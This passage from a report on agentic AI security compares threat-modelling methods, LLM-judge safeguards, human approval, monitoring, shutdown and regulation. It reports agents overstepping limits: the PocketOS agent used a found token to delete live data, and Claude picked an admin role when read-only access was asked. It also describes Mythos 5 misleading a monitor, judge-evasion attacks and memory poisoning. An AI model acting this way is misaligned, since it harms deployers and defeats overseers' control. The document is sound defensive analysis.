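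Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend it for agents. It concentrates on unsafe interactions between parts of a system, whereas older techniques such as fault tree analysis concentrate on parts that break, as *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains. For the invoice agent, the four steps might go like this:

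1. The company lists the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is money paid to a fraudster, and another is an honest supplier left without its money.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who sends commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The clerk instructs the agent, the agent sends payments to the bank, and the bank returns confirmations.
3. It goes through every command and asks when that command would be unsafe.
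4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about, and writes a rule to prevent it.

The third step uses a short checklist. Applied to the command "send a payment", it gives:

| Type | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent withholds payment from a supplier that has changed banks |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent pays an account that isn't in the supplier database |
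| Given too early or too late | The agent pays before anyone has confirmed that the goods arrived |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a standard form for each entry: source, type, control action, context and link to a hazard. The entry "The agent withholds a payment when a supplier has changed banks, which leaves the supplier unpaid" has all five parts.

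This approach suits agents well because the analyst doesn't need to know in advance why an agent misbehaves. One rule about payees can block a payment to the wrong account, whatever caused it. The PocketOS deletion, which was hard to place on the lists of agent risks, is easy to state as an unsafe action: the agent deletes a storage volume that holds live data.

The main drawback of STPA is the amount of work it takes. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. An agent with a shell is even harder to analyse because it has no fixed list of commands. The analyst has to group possible commands under headings such as "delete data", and the result depends on how well they choose the groups.

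Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to a system whose language models call outside services, and reports that a model worked through the checklist effectively. But AI-assisted analysis tools need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) ran STPA on AI-assisted safety tools and found hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report emailed with unresolved errors.

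### What the agent can do

ARC comes mainly from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and is separate from the TrustX framework with the same initials. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue that threat modelling with MAESTRO or OWASP's guide is too complex for many developers. They start instead from capabilities, meaning the actions a system can take on its own, such as running code or making business transactions. Several search tools may give an agent the same capability, so an organisation can write one set of rules for searching the web rather than one for each product.

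A development team first lists its agent's components (model, instructions, tools and memory), its design (how agents connect, what each may access, how people monitor them) and its capabilities. The team then looks these up in a central risk register, where every entry combines one of these elements with a failure mode and a hazard. The three failure modes are that the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. For the invoice agent, combining "business transactions" with "agent fails" could give the risk of paying a misread amount.

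The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, keeps the risks that reach the organisation's thresholds, and adopts the matching controls. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ARC treats accidents as one of its three failure modes, so it covers them more evenly than OWASP's agentic Top 10 does.

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. For a research assistant, 38 risks apply, 10 of them pass the thresholds, and the team has 17 controls to put in place. For a coding agent, 48 risks apply and 25 pass. The coding agent has more capabilities, but its hypothetical owner also set a lower likelihood threshold, so the difference between 10 and 25 doesn't measure how much riskier it is.

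The thresholds could exclude rare disasters. In the research example, a risk has to reach 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Theft of the invoice agent's payment key would probably score too low on likelihood to pass, although it was the largest expected loss left once the controls on hostile invoices were in place. A company using ARC would do better to multiply the two scores, or to keep every risk with the highest impact however unlikely it seems.

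The procedure is also weak on combinations of capabilities. Khoo and colleagues list risks that arise when several capabilities interact among the common residual risks, which a team considers only after choosing its controls. The invoice agent's main danger is that it can both read strangers' email and send money, so the team should consider that combination first. Khoo and colleagues also leave empirical validation to future work. The two examples show that a team could complete the procedure, but not that it would find the right risks.

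### Threat domains, life cycles and diagrams

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), by Narajala and Narayan of Amazon Web Services, presents the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), which stays closer to ordinary security practice. An analyst checks a description of an agent against nine threats in five domains, one of which covers threats that persist over time. The framework also relates the threats to STRIDE's categories, so a company can add the results to an existing threat model.

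The time domain draws attention to damage that grows after the attacker has left. One of the nine threats includes "belief loops", in which an agent keeps retrieving false material from its memory and reinforcing it. Suppose the invoice agent saves a fraudster's account number, pays it in March, and records that it has paid this supplier at this account. In April, that record makes the account look established. An analyst would call the original false note tampering, but the March record is accurate, so a search for altered data wouldn't find it.

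*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) judges ATFAA and its companion set of safeguards strongest on infrastructure and trust boundaries. It finds their coverage weakest on what happens inside the model, user interface design and behaviour that emerges when several agent frameworks work together. An analyst who relied only on these two might miss a misleading approval screen, for example.

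MAAIS (Multilayer Agentic AI Security) is closer to a catalogue of safeguards. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) group controls into seven layers: infrastructure, data, models, agent execution, accountability, user access, and monitoring. A company works through them for each stage of the system's life. For data, the stages run from collection through training and daily use to deletion. This would prompt the invoice company to ask what happens to old suppliers' bank details when it retires the agent, which a review of the running system could easily miss. Arora and Hastings promise a step-by-step approach but leave clear guidance for each layer to later work, so for now a company has to devise much of the procedure itself.

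*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) puts an A for "AI agent-specific attacks" in front of STRIDE's six categories. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. The user submits a system diagram, and three AI models that can read images each list threats to its components. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the three lists and writes a final one, with a category, component, description and remedy for each threat.

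Automation could make it practical to repeat threat modelling whenever someone adds a tool. But the models can assess only what is on the diagram. The token that the PocketOS agent found was in an unrelated file, and probably nobody would have put it on the diagram.

### Tests of whether the methods find threats

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, a different paper from the one that introduced ATFAA, tested MAESTRO on a working system. They built an agent that watches network traffic, reports problems and adjusts its own settings. They then listed ten threats, assigned them to MAESTRO's layers and scored each one as

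R = P × I × E

where P is likelihood, I is impact and E is how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness, all on a scale from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion got the maximum score of 27. The lowest score was 9.

They staged two of the ten. In one test, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second. The agent's dashboard, which normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, then took more than 13. (The paper also gives a normal interval of 5 to 6 seconds and, elsewhere, a 13-fold increase, so the size of the effect is uncertain.) In the other, they added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that it was under heavy threat and captured traffic for much longer, which produced huge files and slowed its analysis.

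Both attacks worked, so two of the listed threats were real. However, the researchers chose attacks that were already on their list, tested them on a system they had built themselves, and compared MAESTRO with no other method. Flooding is also a standard denial-of-service attack, a category STRIDE already covers. The test shows that MAESTRO can help a team find some real threats, but not how many it misses.

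The memory test also casts doubt on the scores. Zambare and colleagues had rated this kind of poisoning hard to exploit, which gave it a 9, the joint lowest score. After the test they described it as a low-effort, high-impact attack. With the highest rating for ease of exploitation, it would have scored 27, the same as resource exhaustion. The right score depends on whether an attacker can write to the history file, which the researchers edited by hand. The paper also gives four of the ten threats different primary layers in different tables. Separate teams would probably be even less consistent.

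ASTRIDE's evaluation provides less evidence of how well it finds threats. Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 diagrams, paired each with labelled threats, and used two-thirds of them for training and set aside a sixth, roughly 200, for testing. But they don't report what share of the threats the models found or how often they raised false alarms. They show that the models' errors fell during training, with signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

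Bandara and colleagues also give before-and-after examples. In one diagram, a model listed only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also listed poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The training taught the model to look for these threats, so a longer list was to be expected, and the extra entries could be right or wrong. The researchers conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they would need scores on the test diagrams to support this, and even good scores would mainly show agreement with generated labels. *Beyond the Mandate* considered ASTRIDE for its own comparison but found no public materials for reproducing ASTRIDE's analysis.

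Arora and Hastings matched 12 of the attacker tactics in MITRE ATLAS to the seven layers of MAAIS, assigning each tactic to one or two layers. They matched credential theft with user access, for example, and reconnaissance with monitoring. They call the exercise preliminary but also say it helps confirm that the design effectively addresses the tactics. It shows only that the two lists can be matched, since the table would look the same if a company filled all seven layers with useless controls.

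*Beyond the Mandate*, which examines a protocol that lets agents make payments, comes closest to comparing methods directly. Its researchers first catalogued threats using a method based on MAESTRO. They then gave STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to produce STRIDE analyses, a description of the protocol that omitted MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's entries. A language model judged which threats in the catalogue also appeared in STRIDE-GPT's output, and the researchers checked the threats in that output against the catalogue.

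This design is better than matching categories because it compares specific threats facing one system. However, it uses the catalogue as the answer key, so a threat that both methods missed would not count against either. The researchers also acknowledge that the two analyses shared some definitions, which may have raised the measured agreement.

### A safeguard with measured results

The most detailed figures in this area concern four layers of protection proposed in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, March 2026). A sandbox isolates the agent's code from the rest of the computer. A separate language model, the judge, compares each proposed tool call with the user's task and allows or blocks it. Agents exchange signed messages and hold narrow, short-lived permissions. A log that nobody can alter records every call.

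Ge mainly tested the judge, using 1,081 artificial tool calls in Chinese and in English translation. 504 were harmless and 577 were malicious, including 120 from malicious plug-ins. Ge tried five language models as the judge. They blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of the malicious calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned documents, while two smaller text-comparison models caught fewer than 10%. The language models also blocked 3.2% to 37.7% of the harmless calls.

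Those false alarms matter because real attacks are rare. If a share π of all calls is malicious, and the judge blocks a share b of malicious calls and a share f of harmless ones, then the share of blocks that are justified is

bπ / (bπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 100 calls in 10,000 are malicious. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the English results imply that about 95 of the 100 would be stopped, along with about 1,218 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about one block in 14 would be justified. Ge's English figures for three single judges and one pair are:

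| Judge | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Justified blocks if 1% of calls are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.5% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.0% | 23.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with GPT-4o-mini reviewing its blocks | 92.6% | 6.7% | 12.3% |

A second opinion helps, but most blocks would still be mistakes. Ge therefore advises against relying on the judge alone, and suggests sending its blocks to a person or using automatic rollback.

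The interception rates probably overstate how well the judges would stop a determined attacker. GPT-4o-mini wrote the test calls and was also one of the judges, although a model from another company did about as well. Ge also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the judge. When Ge wrote 30 calls specifically to evade the judge, GPT-4o-mini blocked only half of them, and the two Qwen models in the table blocked 63%. On 100 attacks from an outside benchmark, two judges blocked 99% and 100%, but Ge had removed the conversation around each malicious call, which may have made the calls easier to spot.

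The judge would also struggle with the invoice fraud, because it is given only the task and the proposed call. A payment to a fraudster's account looks consistent with "pay this week's invoices" unless the judge can check the supplier database. Ge's results for malicious plug-ins, which do their advertised job but also do something harmful, are consistent with this. The judges that didn't simply block most plug-ins caught only about 75% to 94% of the malicious ones.

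Ge ran all four layers together on just 100 calls, half of them malicious. The system blocked 96% of the malicious calls and 16% of the harmless ones, and the judge made every block. The other three layers added about 18 milliseconds to a total of nearly a second. The experiment shows that a judge stops many simple attacks and that the other layers are fast, but whether those layers stop any attacks is still untested.

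Ge also used the architecture to look for weaknesses in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. In a March 2026 review of its source code, Ge found that isolation was optional, that plug-ins declared their own permissions with no independent check, and that a compromised agent could overwrite the logs. This is closer to a test of threat finding because OpenClaw is a real system. But Ge searched for departures from the four layers, so the review can't show what the architecture leaves out.

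### What a fair comparison would measure

No published study appears to have had independent teams model the same agent with different methods. None of the evaluations above checks a method's predictions against later incidents, either. Huang used MAESTRO to analyse the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents after they happened, when the threats were already known.

A useful study could take one agent, such as the invoice agent connected to a test bank, and plant faults in it. The organisers would randomly assign teams to MAESTRO, STPA, ARC or plain STRIDE, with the same documents and time limit. Some teams should get no method, since experienced engineers might do just as well without one. Testers would then try to carry out every threat the teams had listed.

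The most important result is the share of confirmed threats that a team missed, and the planted faults give a minimum list to count against. False alarms are listed threats that testers can't make happen after a serious attempt. Each one may lead a company to pay for a safeguard it doesn't need. Hours of work also matter, because a method that finds 18 threats in two days may be more useful to a small company than one that finds 20 in three weeks.

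Agreement between teams using the same method shows how far the result depends on who does the work. If A and B are the sets of threats that two teams find, a simple measure is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one team finds 20 real threats, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. They found 25 between them, so their agreement is 10/25, or 40%. The same numbers give a rough estimate of the total. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the threats. Since it found 15, the total would be about 30, of which both teams missed 5. Teams with the same checklist tend to miss the same things, so the true number missed is likely to be higher.

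Checking against later incidents would take longer but wouldn't depend on the organisers' imagination. Teams would write threat models for several deployed agents and seal them. A year later, judges would check which real failures each team had listed and how highly it had ranked them. They would need a strict rule for what counts as a match, because an entry like "the agent may misuse its permissions" fits almost any incident. From an entry like "the agent may use a token it finds on the developer's computer to delete live data", the company would know which token to remove.

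## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

Even a careful threat model misses some failures, so a company also has to supervise its agent while the agent is running. It can have a person approve actions in advance, keep records that reveal problems, and prepare a way to stop the agent. Approval fails when people stop reading what they approve. Monitoring fails when the records are incomplete or the agent can alter them, and a shutdown fails when the agent's access remains active after someone switches off the program.

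### Choosing which actions need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A simple version asks whether anyone can undo the action and how far its effects reach. For the invoice agent, that might give:

| | Affects only the agent's own work | Affects other people or systems |
|---|---|---|
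| Easy to undo | Draft a payment list: no approval | Schedule a payment that the clerk can cancel until tomorrow: tell the clerk |
| Hard to undo | Delete the only copy of its notes: make a backup first | Pay a new bank account at once: get approval |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar scheme in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the user's project, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) lets the user review them afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through an automated check.

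As with permission checks, sorting actions one at a time can miss harmful combinations. For example, an edit to a program is easy to reverse only until somebody runs the program.

Reversibility also depends on how engineers design the surrounding system. Railway made deletions through its API reversible by adding a 48-hour delay. If a company holds its agent's payments for a day, a clerk can review them together without being interrupted for each one.

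The Five Eyes agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A hijacked invoice agent, for example, would probably classify a fraudulent payment as routine. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

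### What the approver has to see

Suppose the fraudster has copied a genuine invoice from Hartley Supplies, and the clerk gets the prompt "Pay Hartley Supplies $48,000?" The name and amount are what she expects. To catch the fraud, she needs to see that the account number came from an email and differs from the one in the supplier database.

The harness should take these facts from the company's own records and show them beside the tool call. If the model writes the description, a hijacked or mistaken model can make a bad payment sound ordinary. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from auto mode's check on tool calls so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A human approver may need the agent's explanation, but she also needs independent information to check it against.

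Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An approver who saw only the purpose, "set up billing access", would have had no reason to refuse.

Approval also needs a clear scope. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, its automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The clerk's approval should likewise cover one payee, one account and one amount, and should lapse if the agent changes any of them.

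### The review load

If agents take N actions, each review takes t seconds, and each reviewer works H hours in the period, the number of full-time reviewers needed is

N × t / (3,600 × H)

Suppose a large company's coding agents take 1.28 million actions in four weeks and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. The reviews take about 10,700 hours. If each reviewer works 160 hours in those four weeks without breaks, the company needs 67 full-time reviewers.

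The job becomes feasible if the company sorts the actions first and has people review only the irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API appear irreversible. At that rate, the company would have 10,240 actions to review. Five or six people could review them all, even if they spent five minutes on each action, ten times as long as before.

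The 0.8% is a rough guide because Claude classified the calls and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. An agent that mostly sends payments would have a much higher share. The estimate also treats each call separately, so it could miss a harmful combination of calls.

### Why people approve by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Approval prompts encourage it because nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose a clerk gets 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Spending 30 seconds on each would take her 100 minutes a day to catch about one dangerous request a week. Clicking "allow" without reading saves her that time and is still the right decision 99.9% of the time. She may never hear about the dangerous requests she approved, so she comes to believe that reading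 the prompts is a waste of time.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. People do seem to engage more with plans, but they may reject one simply because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone.

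### How users supervise agents in practice

The best data on everyday supervision come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

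That interpretation is reasonable, but others also fit the data. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study appeared. Anyone who reached 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have behaved differently from the start.

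Not every interruption is a safety measure. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The common reasons listed do not include preventing harm as a separate category. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, so even an attentive user may interrupt too late.

People also appear to supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks involved a person in some way, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only if the model detects its own uncertainty.

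Some users remove the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. UpGuard (2026), a company that sells risk-management software, examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files in public code repositories and found that one in five developers let their agents delete files without restriction. The agents may never have used that permission, and developers who publish their settings may not be typical.

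### An experiment on approvers

Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people catch dangerous actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

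The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode and the testers' review together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This is barely more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught only about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

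The catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse over time, but it doesn't report whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who click quickly would see more prompts, which could also explain the fall. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures.

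The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than an engineer protecting a live database. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a good result for auto mode. Its earlier tests had less favorable results. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate, the illustrative company with 1.28 million actions would have about 5,100 mistaken blocks in four weeks, although Claude can often continue by a different route.

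Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. For many users, a program is therefore the first to approve or reject an agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

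### What different records reveal

Monitoring can catch what approvers miss, but each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record | What it reveals about a payment | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The tool call, its inputs, the result and the time | Why the agent made the payment |
| Identity record | Which agent acted, with which credential and on whose authority | Whether a hostile invoice had influenced the agent |
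| Model reasoning | What the model wrote about its aims before acting | Any influence that the model didn't write down or described wrongly |

An agent's actions alone can be hard to interpret. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Sophos of a week of its own data. Coding agents doing ordinary work set off alarms designed for human intruders, for instance by decrypting passwords stored in a browser or listing saved credentials. The security team can use an identity record to see that the activity came from a developer's agent. But the team can't safely ignore all such alarms, because the PocketOS agent that went looking for a token was also a developer's agent.

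In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' written reasoning showed that some of them knew they were out of bounds. But written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated, which led a monitor to overlook its attack. Developers report that written reasoning has become a less reliable sign of what a model is doing. The Five Eyes agencies recommend looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. For example, if the invoice agent writes that it is paying a registered supplier but the account number isn't in the database, the mismatch is a better warning than either record alone.

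### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own logs can destroy the evidence of a failure. It might do so unintentionally, by deleting old log files to free up disk space, or on an attacker's instructions if it has been hijacked. The agencies therefore recommend running agents in separate environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

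Removing write access doesn't help if the log holds the model's account of events instead of the actual tool calls. The company should also compare its log with someone else's records, such as the bank's statement. The agencies similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. They also warn that tools may operate outside what the company monitors. If a tool passes the invoice data to another service, the company's log may show only that the agent called the tool.

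### What NIST found missing

Monitoring practice is still immature. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with specialists from government, academia and industry. It found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do once someone found an anomaly.

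Several of the gaps matter especially for agents. Logs are fragmented when a system runs across many machines, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up as a system grows. On model reasoning, the report only calls for more research into how to build and use monitors.

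Information is also split between organisations that have little incentive to share it. In the invoice example, the model developer might have the record of the model's output, the deployer the record of the approval, and the bank the record of the transfer. Combining these records could expose personal data or break a confidentiality promise to a customer, so Rao and colleagues treat privacy as a separate barrier.

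The report collects specialists' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is or how much harm it causes. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, and covered AI systems in general. The report is therefore good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but it doesn't show which gap a deployer should close first.

### Stopping more than one process

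Once monitoring reveals a problem, the obvious response is to stop the program that runs the agent. This ends the cycle of tool calls in that program, but other things can carry on:

- An access token usually works until it expires or someone revokes it, and a copy can work from another computer.
- Sub-agents may be running as separate programs. The Five Eyes agencies warn that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent has created.
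- A scheduled task may start the agent again the next morning, and the bank may still send payments that the agent has already queued.

An agent can also leave behind a way to access a system after its session ends, such as a login key or a scheduled job. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block attempts to install either.

Containment by authorisation means withdrawing the agent's permissions at every service it uses, so that the bank, the inbox and the supplier database all reject its requests even if its programs are still running. This doesn't require finding every process or relying on the agent to cooperate, which matters because, as the agencies warn, an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

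The agencies' recommended safeguards for permissions make this possible. If services check the agent registry at every request, removing an agent takes effect at its next request. Records of who delegated what let the company cut off sub-agents along with their parent. Regularly comparing the registry with the agents running can also reveal unregistered sub-agents.

Suspending an agent's identity may not end all its access. Some services accept a valid token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it, so a one-hour token could keep working for up to an hour after the suspension. Suspension also wouldn't disable a credential that the agent found and that belongs to someone else, like the one in the PocketOS case. The company has to replace every credential the agent could have reached.

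Stopping an agent quickly also limits the damage. If a hijacked agent sends a $2,000 payment every minute, and staff take 40 minutes to notice and another five to cut off its access, the company loses $90,000. If the payment service automatically suspends the agent after three payments to unfamiliar accounts, the company loses $6,000. The agencies recommend automatic restrictions of this kind when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic's Claude Code has a milder version, which returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

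Stopping an agent suddenly can cause damage. If the agent has paid 30 invoices but recorded only 29, the next run may pay one twice. The company needs a safe stopping point, or a way to reconcile its records with the bank's before anyone restarts the agent. The agencies recommend fail-safe defaults and a way to return to a known good state, but they report no tests of how well these work. A deployer can test the shutdown itself by starting the agent with two sub-agents and a scheduled task on the bank's test system, suspending the agent, and counting the requests that still succeed.

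### Approval compared with limits and audits

Instead of approving each action, people can set limits in advance and audit the results later. Approval is most justified when an action is rare, serious and hard to specify. For example, a clerk who knows that a supplier closed last month can stop a payment to it before the money leaves, even if the payment satisfies every written rule. Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision, provided that person had the time and information to make it.

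Pre-set limits work the same way on the thousandth action as on the first, and at any hour. But they cover only what somebody thought to restrict, and a spending limit allows every payment below it.

A later audit can find some of what the limits allowed. If an auditor checks a random share q of all actions, and m of them were harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is

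1 − (1 − q)^m

An auditor who checks a random 2% of payments has about a 64% chance of drawing at least one fraudulent payment if there are 50, but only a 2% chance if there is just one. Sampling therefore works well for discovering repeated fraud but poorly for discovering one large theft. The auditor also has to recognise a fraudulent payment once it is drawn, and by then the money may be gone.

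Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the review-load calculation and the low catch rate in the experiment support its argument. This evidence doesn't support removing people from the most serious decisions. The Five Eyes agencies want human approval before any high-impact action, which is compatible with Anthropic's advice on production systems.

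The company could let the invoice agent pay registered suppliers without the clerk's approval, up to a cap that the bank enforces, and audit a sample of these payments each month. The clerk would review only requests involving new or changed accounts. She might then see five requests a day instead of 200, and have time to phone the supplier about each one. To check that she still reads them, the company can occasionally insert a simulated fraudulent request and record whether she rejects it.

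## What governments ask of developers and deployers

The invoice company can largely set its own payment caps, audits and approval rules, because governments have mostly issued advice about agents and made few binding rules. The main instruments are the guide from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, a framework from Singapore's government, a standards programme in the United States, and the European Union's AI Act. Only the AI Act is law, and its duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

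| Instrument | Who should act | What they should do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guide | Developers, vendors, deployers | Use agents for low-risk tasks only, keep access narrow, manage agents within ordinary cyber security | No |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Deployers | Limit agents in advance, set human checkpoints, test, inform users | No |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Standards bodies, developers, researchers | Agree on standards and protocols, study agent identity and security | No |
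| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Document the model; manage risks if it is among the most capable | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Agent builders, deployers | Manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### The Five Eyes guide and its low-risk rule

The Australian Signals Directorate published the guide on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide's advice on design is mainly for developers, its advice on development is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. A company buying an agent can therefore use the design chapter as a list of questions for the seller.

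The guide's strictest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also says they should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. If organisations followed the guide literally, the invoice agent could draft a list of payments but probably could not send $50,000 to a supplier.

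Many organisations already use agents in ways the guide advises against. The guide opens by stating that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities, though it gives no figures. The usage data described earlier are mixed. Few of the tool calls that Anthropic examined appear irreversible, but many Claude Code sessions start without permission checks. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job when it found a token that could delete live data. Practice seems to depart from the advice more in the access agents have than in the tasks people give them.

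A low-risk task can also end in harm. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions a case in Canada where Meta's Muse agent gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address, then arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. Few people would have classed a second-hand sale as sensitive. The agencies partly anticipate this problem by recommending oversight mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. A deployer applying the low-risk rule should therefore consider what the agent could access as well as what it will be asked to do.

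The low-risk rule is also hard to reconcile with the guide's advice to require human approval for high-stakes actions, because an organisation that followed the rule would have no such actions to approve. The agencies may regard the approval advice as a fallback for organisations that ignore the rule. Or they may regard the rule as a starting point, since they also recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing access. The agencies have not relaxed the rule. The Canadian edition of the guide, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), kept the same advice when the centre revised the page on 10 September, after the summer's incidents.

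The agencies' other main recommendation is to manage agent security within existing cyber security programmes. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other systems. For the invoice company, this means putting the agent's credentials in the same inventory as everyone else's and sending its alerts to the same security team. The PocketOS case supports this argument, because a long-lived token with too much access would have been dangerous even without AI. However, the agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for agents and that the relevant standards are immature.

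### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore starts from deployment. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations that build agents in-house or buy them from others. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, the framework has four dimensions. Applied to the invoice agent, they might mean the following:

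- To assess and bound the risks in advance, the company decides whether paying invoices is a suitable job for an agent, then limits its autonomy, tools and data. The agent might pay registered suppliers only.
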